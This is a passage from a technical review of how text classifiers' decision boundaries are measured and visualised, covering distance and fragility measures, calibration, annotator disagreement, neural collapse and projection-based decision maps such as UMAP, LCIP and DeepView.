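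λ is generally large near a boundary and small well inside a class, according to *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023). *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) adds that near the boundary between two classes, the output is most sensitive to movement at right angles to the boundary. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) found the same pattern in particle physics data, where ellipses representing equal changes in the output were elongated parallel to the boundary. A point can move a long way along the boundary before the model's output changes much, so stretching the space in that direction leaves λ unchanged.

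Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry matters*, proposed λ as a measure of how fragile a text's classification is. They tested it on Yelp reviews with three dated kinds of classifier: a convolutional network, a recurrent network (LSTM) and FastText, which is simple and fast. For 1,000 reviews, they repeatedly replaced about 10% of the words with words that had similar vectors, and recorded how often the prediction changed. The correlation between λ and how often it changed was 0.30 for the convolutional network and 0.38 for each of the other two.

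For another 500 reviews, Datta and colleagues shifted the input vectors along the most sensitive direction and searched for the smallest shift that changed the prediction. The correlation between the size of this shift and λ was between −0.36 and −0.41. Reviews with a higher λ tended to need smaller shifts, but a correlation of −0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variance, so λ is a poor predictor of the shift a single review needs.

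Their hand-picked examples are more striking. The convolutional network classified one positive film review, with a λ of 5.25, as negative when "preferred" replaced "favorite". A negative review with a λ of 0.0008 stayed negative even after the researchers changed "worst" to "best" and "poorly" to "brilliantly". With BERT, however, the review they chose as fragile had a λ of 0.78 and the stable one 0.55, so the two were not clearly separated. The latest version of the paper, from October 2021, is still labelled "Ongoing Work".

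Datta and colleagues also state that the Fisher metric does not depend on the architecture as long as the probabilities stay the same. This is true of path lengths measured with the metric, but not of λ. In the worked example, multiplying the embeddings by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 reduces λ from 2.6 to 0.026, so λ, like the raw distance, cannot be compared between models without a correction for scale.

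### Counting word changes

The most direct measure of a text's distance from the boundary is the smallest number of word edits that changes its predicted class. This number does not depend on the scale of any vector space, so it can be compared between models as long as the permitted edits are the same.

Calculating the exact distance is rarely feasible. Replacing one token of the book review gives about 480,000 variants, and replacing two gives about 108 billion. Search methods test only a small selection of these, so the distance they find is an upper limit. A short distance suggests fragility only when the edit preserves the meaning, as replacing "favorite" with "preferred" roughly does. If "great condition" becomes "poor condition", the prediction should change.

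The sentence "The book was in great condition" shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a classifier uses only the adjective and represents it by a number x, which is 1 for "great", 0.1 for "fair" and −1 for "poor". The encoder calculates h = tanh(2x), and the head multiplies h by 4 with no bias. The boundary is at x = 0, where h is also 0.

| Measure | With "great" | With "fair" |
|---|---|---|
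| Score | 3.86 | 0.79 |
| Distance in the representation space | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| True distance in the input space | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score divided by gradient length, in the input space | 6.8 | 0.10 |
| λ in the input space (low means stable) | 0.006 | 12.7 |
| Fewest word replacements | 1 | 1 |

With "great", the sentence is almost as far from the boundary as this encoder can place any text, since tanh never exceeds 1. The gradient estimate overestimates the true input distance almost sevenfold because tanh is nearly flat at that point, so small shifts barely change the score. The low λ suggests great stability for the same reason, but replacing "great" with "poor" changes the class. Gradients and Fisher information describe the effect of a tiny shift, whereas replacing a word can move the text far enough to leave the flat region and cross the boundary.

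### Distance to the boundary and distance to the other class

The nearest boundary point may lie in a region where there are no texts. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the distance to the boundary with a second measure, local support, defined as the distance from an embedding to the 20th-nearest example of the class on the other side. A small value means strong support. The two measures can vary independently. In the stretching example, review B stays 0.4 from the boundary, but its distance to C, the only review of the other class, rises from 0.94 to 2.15.

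Gemou and colleagues used synthetic shapes, handwritten digits, chest X-rays, IMDb film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries, so only part of their study concerns text. In every case, they froze a pretrained encoder and trained a linear head on its embeddings. They estimated the distance to the boundary by dividing the score gap by the gradient length, which is practically exact for a linear head with two classes.

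From each embedding, they then searched for a nearby vector that the model would put in the other class. The search moved in small steps within a fixed radius and ended when the class changed or after a fixed number of steps. The success rate is the share of embeddings for which the class changed. For each kind of data, the table shows the two encoders with the most similar accuracy.

| Data | Encoders | Difference in accuracy | Difference in success rate |
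|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | ResNet50 and ViT | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet50 and ViT | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 and ViT | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Film reviews | BERT and RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Posters with plot summaries | CLIP and SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

BERT and RoBERTa were equally accurate on the film reviews, but their success rates differed by 19 percentage points. Differences in embedding scale may explain some of this gap, because all encoders for a given kind of data had the same search radius, which covers less of an encoder's space when its embeddings are larger. Gemou and colleagues found that normalising the local support for scale made almost no difference, but this normalisation does not correct the search radius. Changing the radius or the step size altered the ranking of the models more than changing the optimiser did.

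Comparing heads on the same embeddings avoids the problem of different embedding scales. Gemou and colleagues retrained the head repeatedly, changing only its initial weights. On the film reviews, the success rate varied between heads by up to 0.33 on BERT, 0.19 on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 0.10 on RoBERTa, while accuracy varied by no more than 0.01. The success rate varied most, by 0.59, on posters and plot summaries.

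They attribute this variation to the position of the boundary. That is plausible but somewhat surprising. The loss is convex when the encoder is frozen, so heads with different initial weights should approach similar boundaries if trained long enough. But they stopped training early, based on validation accuracy, so some heads may still have been far from the optimum.

The search may also contribute. It raises the score of the target class instead of the difference between the two scores, so with a linear head it moves along the target class's weight vector, which is generally not the shortest route to the boundary. Adding the same vector to the weights of both outputs would change this route without changing any prediction. Longer weight vectors also make the steps longer. Two heads with the same boundary could therefore have different success rates.

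Across the datasets, distance to the boundary predicted the outcome of the search on held-out examples much better than accuracy or loss, and adding local support improved the predictions further. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, changed the average distance to the boundary but hardly affected accuracy, and the search succeeded less often for heads with larger average distances. These results all concern vectors, and Gemou and colleagues acknowledge that a vector on the other side of the boundary may not correspond to any plausible text. Finding a counterfactual text therefore requires a search among actual words.

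## Whether texts near the boundary are the ambiguous ones

Delaforge and colleagues interpret a short distance to the boundary as uncertainty. They suggest that users look at texts in order of distance and ask themselves whether they would have classified each one as the model did. They expect users to trust the model more if the texts nearest the boundary are also the ones users find hard.

The expectation that texts near the boundary are the ambiguous ones combines four properties that often occur together but are not the same: a short distance to the boundary, a probability near one half, a high chance of error, and disagreement among human readers.

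### Four properties that can occur separately

Each invented review below has exactly one of the four properties. Different classifiers label the reviews, but their embeddings have the same scale. The chance of error means the error rate on similar reviews, since a single prediction is either right or wrong.

| Review | Length of weight vector | Distance | Probability of predicted class | Errors on similar reviews | Readers who agree |
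|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It came on time and in good condition." | 50 | 0.1 | 0.993 | 1% | 5 of 5 |
| "I could not put it down." | 0.05 | 4 | 0.55 | 2% | 5 of 5 |
| "Wonderful, another copy with half the pages missing." | 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 60% | 5 of 5 |
| "Exactly like her last novel." | 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 2% | 3 of 5 |

The review about delivery is only 0.1 from the boundary, but its score is 5 because the weight vector is long. "I could not put it down" is 4 from the boundary, but a short weight vector gives it a score of only 0.2, although the classifier is nearly always right about such reviews. The classifier gets the sarcastic review wrong, though no human reader would. Readers disagree about whether "exactly like her last novel" is praise, but the classifier has learned which label the majority usually chooses.

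In any one classifier with a linear head, a text's distance from the boundary determines its predicted probability, so the first two reviews could not come from the same model. Distance does not determine error rates or human disagreement in this way.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For two classes, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the condition as

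P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

Here f(X) is the model's probability that text X is positive, and Y is 1 if the text really is positive. If the model is calibrated, 90% of the texts that receive a probability of 0.9 are positive. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If half of all reviews are positive, a model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

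The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts texts into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class, and compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b and n the total. Suppose a classifier labels 800 reviews with a mean confidence of 0.98 and gets 93% of them right. It labels another 200 with a mean confidence of 0.70 and gets 60% right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

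This classifier makes 80 errors among the 200 uncertain reviews and 56 among the 800 confident ones. A review near the boundary is much more likely to be misclassified, yet 41% of all errors lie far from the boundary, because most reviews do. Even with perfect calibration, a confidence of 0.98 would leave 16 errors among the 800. Errors among the confident reviews may also be concentrated in one kind of text, such as sarcastic reviews, and an average over all 800 would not show this.

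A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a positive number, the temperature, before the logistic function converts it to a probability. With a temperature of 2.1, a score of 4.0 becomes 1.9 and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.87. This is equivalent to dividing the weights and the bias by the temperature, so the boundary and all distances to it stay the same.

Correcting for class weights, by contrast, moves the boundary. Developers often weight errors on a rare class more heavily during training, which raises the probabilities the model gives to that class. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) removes this effect by subtracting the logarithm of each class's weight from that class's score. The largest weight was 147, for fear in a German dataset, so the correction lowers the score for fear by about 5. Some texts that were well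 inside the region for fear may then be near its edge or outside it.

### How well calibrated fine-tuned text classifiers are

In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) measured the calibration error of RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on standard language tasks. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

| Task | Training examples | Error after full fine-tuning | Error with LoRA |
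|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 105,000 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Is one sentence a paraphrase of the other? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (RTE) | 2,500 | 0.104 | 0.124 |
| Is the sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 with both methods, and neither method was better calibrated on every task. The sentiment classifier, which is the closest to the book-review example, had the smallest error after full fine-tuning. The study is small, and its description of the model is inconsistent because it names RoBERTa-large but gives a vector size of 768, which is the size for the smaller RoBERTa-base.

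The three tasks with the fewest examples have the largest errors after full fine-tuning, but more data does not reliably reduce them. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a calibration error that varied between 4.1% and 9.6% as the training set grew, with no steady decline. The model was overconfident throughout. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it, even though training included temperature scaling.

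A temperature fitted on one kind of text may also fail on another. For the encoders in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, the best temperature on familiar data averaged 2.1. On texts from other sources, two encoders still had calibration errors of 0.120 and 0.101 after this correction. Predictions at the same distance from the boundary can therefore be less reliable for one collection of texts than for another.

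Replacing the encoder with a prompted language model would not obviously help. In tasks where a text can have several labels, *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) found that fine-tuned classifiers were more accurate and better calibrated than ones based on large language models.

### What majority labels leave out

When several people judge a text, the majority vote usually becomes its label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing literature arguing that this can discard meaningful information.

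The loss function shows what the network misses. Suppose three of five readers call a review positive. With the majority label, the loss is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, exactly as it would if all five readers had agreed. If the votes themselves are the target, the loss is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6, or a score of 0.41. Training on the votes thus draws a disputed review towards the boundary, while training on the majority label pushes it away. Majority labels can still produce intermediate probabilities if many similar reviews have conflicting labels and the network cannot tell them apart.

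*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares training on majority labels with training on the full set of human votes. One of its datasets, ChaosNLI, contains 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers calculated the entropy of the votes and of the model's probabilities. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. After training on majority labels, the correlation between the two entropies was only 0.13, so human disagreement accounted for less than 2% of the variance in the model's uncertainty. Training on the full votes raised the correlation to 0.28 and the accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%.

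On a second dataset, where people rated how polite texts were, the correlation was 0.33 with majority labels and also rose with the full votes, while accuracy stayed at 52%. Singh and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a small head, so their results do not show how fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings.

### The Mapper study of disputed tweets

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, examined that rearrangement using 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US presidential election and racial justice. Five American annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on 6,592 of the tweets, including disputed ones, in three passes through the data. They then analysed the embeddings of the 3,057 test tweets, each a vector of 1,024 numbers.

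They used Mapper, an algorithm from 2007 that summarises a cloud of points as a graph:

1. A function known as the lens assigns one number to each embedding, such as its position along the line between the two class means.
2. Mapper divides the range of these numbers into equal intervals and widens them so that neighbouring intervals overlap. Rair and colleagues chose 40 intervals and an overlap of 30%. A tweet in an overlap belongs to both intervals.
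3. Within each interval, a clustering algorithm groups tweets whose full embeddings lie close together. Each group becomes a node of the graph.
4. Mapper draws an edge between two nodes if they have a tweet in common.

Two tweets can have the same lens value and still end up in different nodes, because the clustering uses all 1,024 coordinates. Nodes that are linked directly or through other nodes form a connected component. Only the edges have meaning, so two nodes drawn close together may contain dissimilar tweets. Rair and colleagues chose Mapper because two-dimensional maps such as UMAP can distort the arrangement of the embeddings.

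They repeated the analysis with six lenses: the line between the class means, the direction of greatest variance, the greatest cosine distance to any training tweet, the length of the vector, and two random directions. They calculated each component's purity, the share of its tweets in its most common class, once with the annotators' labels and once with the model's predictions. The table gives averages over the six lenses.

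| Annotators in agreement | Test tweets | Model accuracy | Components with at least 90% label purity | Components with at least 90% prediction purity | Components whose majority prediction matches their majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1,292 | 95.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 909 | 82.2% | 54.8% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 61.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% | 77.7% |

The model made more errors on tweets that annotators disagreed about. When the annotators split three to two, it was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for labelling every such tweet non-offensive. Yet its predictions within components were as uniform for these tweets as for those with a four-to-one split. Rair and colleagues conclude that the model makes confident decisions about whole regions, even where the annotators' labels are mixed.

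The contrast between the two kinds of purity is partly arithmetic. The head gives similar scores to similar embeddings, so a group of close neighbours receives a single prediction unless it straddles the boundary. If all predictions in a component are the same and match the majority label, its label purity equals the model's accuracy there. With an overall accuracy of 61.5%, few sizeable components can reach 90% label purity. The small number of components that straddle the boundary is more informative. In one graph of the disputed tweets, Rair and colleagues point out a single region where the predictions change gradually from non-offensive to offensive.

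The clustering step also leaves out tweets that fit no group. With the two lenses that best separate the classes, it excluded between 20% and 27% of the test tweets after fine-tuning. Tweets that were ambiguous or near the boundary were more likely to be excluded, which could inflate the purity. Exclusion cannot fully explain the high purity, because with the lens based on the greatest cosine distance, the step excluded less than 4% of the tweets and prediction purity was still at least 90% in 93% to 100% of components.

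The choice of encoder mattered more. Only 59.2% of the components for the most disputed tweets had a prediction purity of at least 90% with BERT-Base, and 62.8% with DistilBERT. These figures do not support Rair and colleagues' statement that five other encoders, including these two, showed the same pattern, with nearly perfect prediction purity. The accuracy of both models on the most disputed tweets was within one percentage point of RoBERTa-Large's.

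Rair and colleagues also infer that fine-tuning creates non-convex regions for each class, but the graphs do not establish this. With a linear head, each class's region is convex, and the tweets within it can still form many separate components if there are gaps between them.

Purity does not measure distance either, since a component just beyond the boundary can be as pure as one far from it. Three example tweets, each of which split the annotators three to two, are evidence that disputed tweets can lie far from the boundary.

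| Subject of the tweet | Votes for "offensive" | Model's prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter and Al Sharpton | 3 of 5 | Not offensive | 97.2% |
| Donald Trump's rallies and Joe Biden | 2 of 5 | Not offensive | 97.1% |
| Florida's governor and COVID-19 | 3 of 5 | Not offensive | 96.4% |

The first and third predictions are errors according to the majority label. For a model with two classes, a confidence of 97.2% corresponds to a score of about 3.5, so the error about Black Lives Matter lies slightly farther from the boundary than the correct prediction about Trump's rallies. One changed vote would have reversed any of the three labels, and with it whether the prediction counted as correct. Three selected tweets cannot show how common such cases are, but they show that people can disagree about the label of a text far from the boundary.

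Delaforge and colleagues found a similar problem with labels in their Amazon reviews. In one locality, half of the misclassified reviews were mislabelled or hard even for people to classify. In their fake-news case, however, localities with errors tended to lie nearer the boundary than those without.

### Why few texts remain near the boundary

The training loss itself tends to clear the area around the boundary. For a text with label y (1 or 0) and predicted probability p, the loss falls fastest when the embedding moves in the direction

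(y − p) w

Training therefore pushes the embeddings of positive texts in the direction of the weight vector w and those of negative texts in the opposite direction, at right angles to the boundary. The push, like the change in the head's weights, is proportional to the error, so it is much stronger for a text on the boundary than for one the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. The network cannot move each embedding independently, because all texts share its parameters, but overall training separates the classes. If y is the majority label, a disputed text receives the same push as an undisputed one at the same position.

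Measurements on BERT are consistent with this account. *DirectProbe* (2021) reports that fine-tuning increased the distance between clusters of texts with different labels. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that fine-tuning also drew points with the same label closer together, while largely preserving their original spatial arrangement. It also found that fine-tuning made the training and test sets diverge, so a picture of training texts may show a cleaner separation than one of new texts.

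In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, all texts of a class have the same embedding. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) introduced the idea. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists four properties:

- The embeddings of each class converge to their mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle, measured from their common centre.
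- The head's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The classifier assigns each text to the class with the nearest mean.

With two classes, the boundary would then lie halfway between the two means and at right angles to the line joining them. Every training text would be equally far from it, so distance couldn't be used to tell which texts are ambiguous. A picture of the boundary would show one point on each side.

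Real text classifiers rarely meet the conditions for neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* lists balanced classes and noise-free labels among these conditions, and disputed tweets violate the second. Neural collapse also appears late in training, whereas Rair and colleagues stopped after three passes. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes the phenomenon as well documented but notes that standard training does not enforce it. Collapse also depends on the difficulty of the data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) discusses image results in which the variance within classes was about one ten-thousandth of the variance between them for handwritten digits, but exceeded it for a hard set of photographs.

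Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse in two BERT-Base models, one for detecting toxic online comments and the other for classifying whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, which approaches zero under collapse. The ratio fell at first and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

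This is evidence against full collapse, but it does not establish whether text embeddings collapse. Hill and colleagues analysed vectors with 168,960 and 98,304 coordinates, which equals 220 and 128 token vectors of 768 numbers each. Within a class, the single vectors that summarise each text could be clustered much more tightly than these combined token vectors. The evidence supports partial clustering of the classes, which leaves fewer texts near the boundary but does not make all distances equal.

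### Networks that also reconstruct their input

EBBE-Text is less useful when a network separates the classes strongly. Delaforge and colleagues report that when a network is very confident, few links connect the texts to the boundary, and the points in the drawing may overlap. Some networks also produce localities in which all texts belong to one class, so a user finds no similar text with the opposite prediction. Delaforge and colleagues argue that comparing texts that lie far apart in the network's space would be meaningless, and that the separation may indicate how easy the task was.

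They observed more mixed localities in networks that also learned to reconstruct their input. Such a network must use the same embedding to predict the class and reproduce the original text. If two reviews differ only in "great condition" and "poor condition", classification favours moving their embeddings apart. Reconstruction is easier if the embeddings lie close together, because they must preserve almost the same words. The reviews can then remain neighbours on opposite sides of the boundary, where a user can compare them.

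Delaforge and colleagues judge networks trained with an additional reconstruction task considerably more interpretable, but warn that the task can reduce performance. Their evidence is limited because the networks in their case studies also differed in design, and one classified news headlines instead of reviews. The reconstruction task may therefore not be the only reason for the mixed localities.

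Adding the task also changes the embeddings and the boundary. A developer who adds it to get a more informative picture therefore gets a picture of a different classifier, which may make different errors from the original.

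## Projecting the representation space onto a two-dimensional map

BERT-base gives each text 768 coordinates, which dimension-reduction methods reduce to two so that the texts can be plotted on a flat map. This distorts some of the distances between texts. Three widely used methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, distort different distances. All three place only the texts on the map, so researchers who want to see the decision boundary must add it separately.

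### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most. A text's position along these two directions is its place on the map. The projection can shrink distances between texts but never increase them, so texts that are far apart on the map are also far apart in the representation space, while texts that overlap on the map may still be far apart in that space.

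PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, without using the class labels. Suppose that embeddings have three uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9, 4 and about 1. The head uses only the third, which is 1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one. A flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, but PCA drops the third coordinate, so the map mixes them completely. The boundary can't be drawn as a line on this map either, because each position corresponds to positive vectors, negative vectors and one vector on the boundary. A flat boundary appears as a line on a PCA map only if its weight vector w lies in the plane of the two directions that PCA keeps; otherwise, its projection covers the whole map.

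t-SNE and UMAP try to keep each text's nearest neighbours close to it and give up most of the larger distances. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, describe how UMAP does this. For a text i and another text j at distance d, UMAP calculates the strength of a link:

v = exp(−max(d² − ρ, 0) / σ)

Here ρ is the squared distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σ depends on how crowded the region around i is. UMAP combines the link from i to j with the link from j to i, then searches for map positions that give nearly the same link strengths.

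A text's nearest neighbour always has a link of strength 1, whether the distance between them is 0.5 or 5. The map can therefore place an unusual review, far from all others, as close to its neighbours as a routine review in a dense cluster. t-SNE also adjusts its scale around each text. On both kinds of map, the width of a gap and the density of a cluster are therefore unreliable measures of distance in the representation space. The Mapper graph of disputed tweets avoided this problem.

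A flat boundary can look broken on a t-SNE map. Suppose that reviews of books, kitchenware and electronics form three distant clusters, and that one flat boundary runs through all of them. t-SNE preserves little of how clusters are arranged relative to each other, so it can rotate each one independently. The boundary may then appear as three separate lines at different angles, with the positive reviews on the left of one cluster and on the right of the next.

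The opposite error makes a mixed region look separate. If reviews range continuously from enthusiastic to hostile, t-SNE or UMAP may split them into two clusters. The gap makes it look as if no texts lie near the boundary, although the texts on either side of it may be close neighbours in the representation space, with scores near zero.

An ordinary map can show poorly how a network classifies its inputs. Schulz and colleagues used UMAP to place 300 photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 on a map, then predicted the network's label for each photograph from its five nearest neighbours there. The predictions were right for only 18.3% of the photographs, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes. UMAP used distances between the raw images, where differences in brightness can outweigh differences in content.

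### Colouring the space between the texts

A map can show the classes by shading the areas where each one is common. *Label Forensics* (2025) does this on t-SNE maps of sentences, using a kernel density estimate, which is a smoothed count of the points in each area. The shading shows where the sentences of each class lie, but not how the classifier would label texts that fall between them.

A Voronoi diagram divides the whole map into cells, one for each text. Each cell contains the positions closer to its text than to any other, and its colour shows that text's predicted class. The edges between cells of different colours form the drawn boundary. The diagram needs no synthetic vectors, because every colour comes from the prediction for a real text.

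The classifier has little influence on where the boundary is drawn, however, because an edge between two cells always runs halfway between their texts. If one review scores 4.0 and its neighbour −0.4, the straight line between their embeddings meets the true boundary 91% of the way to the second review, but the Voronoi diagram places it at 50%. Adding or removing a text also moves the edges, even though the classifier stays the same. And if t-SNE misplaces a positive review among negative ones, its cell becomes an isolated positive region that may not exist in the representation space.

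### Classifying every pixel

Decision maps ask the classifier itself about the empty areas. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, compared three kinds and found that none was consistently better than the others. All three follow the same general recipe:

1. Project a set of data points onto a two-dimensional map.
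2. Construct an inverse projection, a function that assigns a high-dimensional vector to every position on the map.
3. Lay a grid of pixels over the map and calculate the vector for each pixel.
4. Classify each vector and colour its pixel by the predicted class.

For a text classifier, the vectors can be artificial text embeddings that go straight to the classification head, so no actual text is needed. The brightness of each pixel can also show the model's confidence.

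In *UnProjection*, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network called NNInv to invert the projection by recovering each data point's original vector from its two map coordinates. After training, it also returns vectors for positions where there is no data. When a user moves the pointer across a map of handwritten digits from a 0 to a 6, NNInv produces the images in between. The user can judge from an image whether a pixel of the map stands for something plausible, but can't do so from a vector of 768 numbers representing a text unless another model turns it back into words.

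An inverse projection learned from a map reproduces the map's errors. In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) therefore filtered out poorly projected points before constructing the inverse projection. Filtering cannot restore a direction that the projection has dropped. In the example with three coordinates, suppose that 60% of the reviews are positive, so the third coordinate has a mean of 0.2. The usual inverse of PCA sets the third coordinate to this mean at every pixel. The head then classifies every pixel as positive, so the decision map has a single colour even though the classifier labels all reviews correctly.

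Distances on a decision map can mislead even where the colours are right. *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2024) used DeepFool on a classifier of handwritten digits to estimate how far each pixel's vector lies from the boundary in the original space. The classifier's confidence was high almost everywhere except beside the drawn boundaries, but some whole regions of the map were close to a boundary in the original space. A pixel's distance on the map from the nearest pixel of another colour did not reflect this closeness.

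Machado and colleagues also calculated how much a pixel's vector changes when the position on the map shifts slightly. Where the change is large, adjacent pixels represent distant vectors, so the exact position of a boundary drawn there means little. Their third view shows the distance from each pixel's vector to the nearest training example. Where that distance is large, a colour indicating high confidence reflects how the classifier extrapolates.

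For a linear head, |s| / ‖w‖ gives the exact distance from each pixel's vector to the decision boundary, so DeepFool is unnecessary. A developer could shade the map by this distance. The shading would be exact for these artificial vectors, but real texts at the same positions may have different scores.

### A thin surface in a large space

A map of 500 × 500 pixels yields 250,000 vectors, but they all lie on one surface in the representation space, because a smooth inverse projection can only bend and stretch the flat sheet of pixels. In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) report that this surface always has an intrinsic dimension of two, regardless of how many dimensions the representation space has. The boundary on a decision map is the line where this surface cuts the true boundary, so the map contains no information about vectors off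 the surface.

A flat boundary can also look curved or broken because the inverse projection can map the plane to a curved surface. Suppose the inverse projection turns the map position (u, v) into the vector (u, v, u² − 1) and the score is the third coordinate. The true boundary is a single plane, but the surface crosses it at both u = 1 and u = −1, so the map shows two parallel lines with a negative strip between two positive areas. A review with the embedding (0, 0, 2) has a positive score, but if the projection places it at (0, 0), it appears in the middle of the negative strip.

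*Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that smoother surfaces approximate the data points less well. A rougher surface can reach more of the points, but then a small movement on the map can cause a large jump in the original space.

The limitation is less serious with a linear head than with a deep classifier working on raw images, because the equation w · h + b = 0 describes the entire boundary, including the parts that the surface misses. The surface still leaves out information about the texts, most of which lie off it.

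### LCIP and ShapDBM

*LCIP* (Loss-Controlled Inverse Projection; Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. It trains one network to summarise in 16 numbers, z, what the projection lost about each data point. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the point from its map position and z. A third predicts the map position from z, and the training penalises accurate predictions so that z contains only information missing from the map.

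For an empty position p, LCIP interpolates z from the surrounding data. The user then chooses a source position on the map and a target data point, and moves a slider, α. The vector for p becomes

Decoder(p, z + αKΔz)

where Δz is the difference between the target's z and the source's, and K falls from 1 at the source towards 0 farther away. Moving the slider pulls the surface around the source towards the target or pushes it away.

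To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues counted the directions that each explained at least 5% of the local variance. They found about two without the slider and about three when they combined the surfaces from 50 slider settings. They tested LCIP on handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, smartphone sensor readings and numerical codes for animal photographs, but not on text. They demonstrated decision maps only on an artificial dataset with three dimensions and six classes. On a text classifier's map, moving the slider could shift the drawn boundary, although the classifier and its true boundary would stay fixed.

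*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) projects Shapley values onto the map instead of the original data. These values divide a model's output among its input features, and each feature's value is its average effect on the output when it joins different subsets of the other features. The inverse projection still maps points back to the original data space, where the classifier can label them.

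The table shows results for t-SNE maps. Map accuracy is the share of data points that lie on a pixel with the class the model predicts for them.

| Images | Model accuracy | Map accuracy, original data | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four classes of photographs (CIFAR-4) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

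The classifier labelled 95% of the house-number images correctly, but its ordinary decision map was broken into small fragments, which misleadingly suggested a poor classifier. Using Shapley values corrected most of this but took about 21 hours of computation. On the other two datasets, using them slightly lowered map accuracy, though Watkin and colleagues found the map for the photographs less fragmented. They used only four of CIFAR-10's ten classes because early maps of all ten were less than 20% accurate.

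The photographs reconstructed by ShapDBM's inverse projection did not resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues consider this acceptable because the map is meant to show the model's behaviour, not the data. But many colours on the map are therefore predictions for images unlike any the classifier would normally receive.

They did not test ShapDBM on text either, but its effect is easy to calculate for a linear head. If we treat the coordinates as independent, each coordinate's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its deviation from its mean. With means of zero, the book review's embedding (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights (1.5, −1.2, 0) give the values (3.0, 1.2, 0), where the third value is zero because the head ignores that coordinate. The projection would emphasise the coordinates that the head uses, which could prevent the failure in the PCA example.

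### How DeepView measures distance

DeepView also brings the classifier into the projection, but does so through the distance between data points. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate a distance between every two data points that combines their ordinary distance with the change in the classifier's output, and use UMAP to turn these distances into a map.
2. Lay a grid over the map and use an inverse projection to find a vector for each grid position.
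3. Run the classifier on these vectors.
4. Colour the background by the predicted class, with stronger colour for greater certainty.

To calculate the distance between x and y, DeepView divides the straight line between them into n equal steps, with the points p₀ = x, p₁, …, pₙ = y. It adds up two quantities over the steps:

d(x, y) = Σ [(1 − λ) d_JS(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ d_S(pᵢ₋₁, pᵢ)]

The sum runs from i = 1 to n, f(p) is the classifier's list of class probabilities at p, and d_S is an ordinary distance, such as the Euclidean distance. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the classifier has influence, to 1, where it has none.

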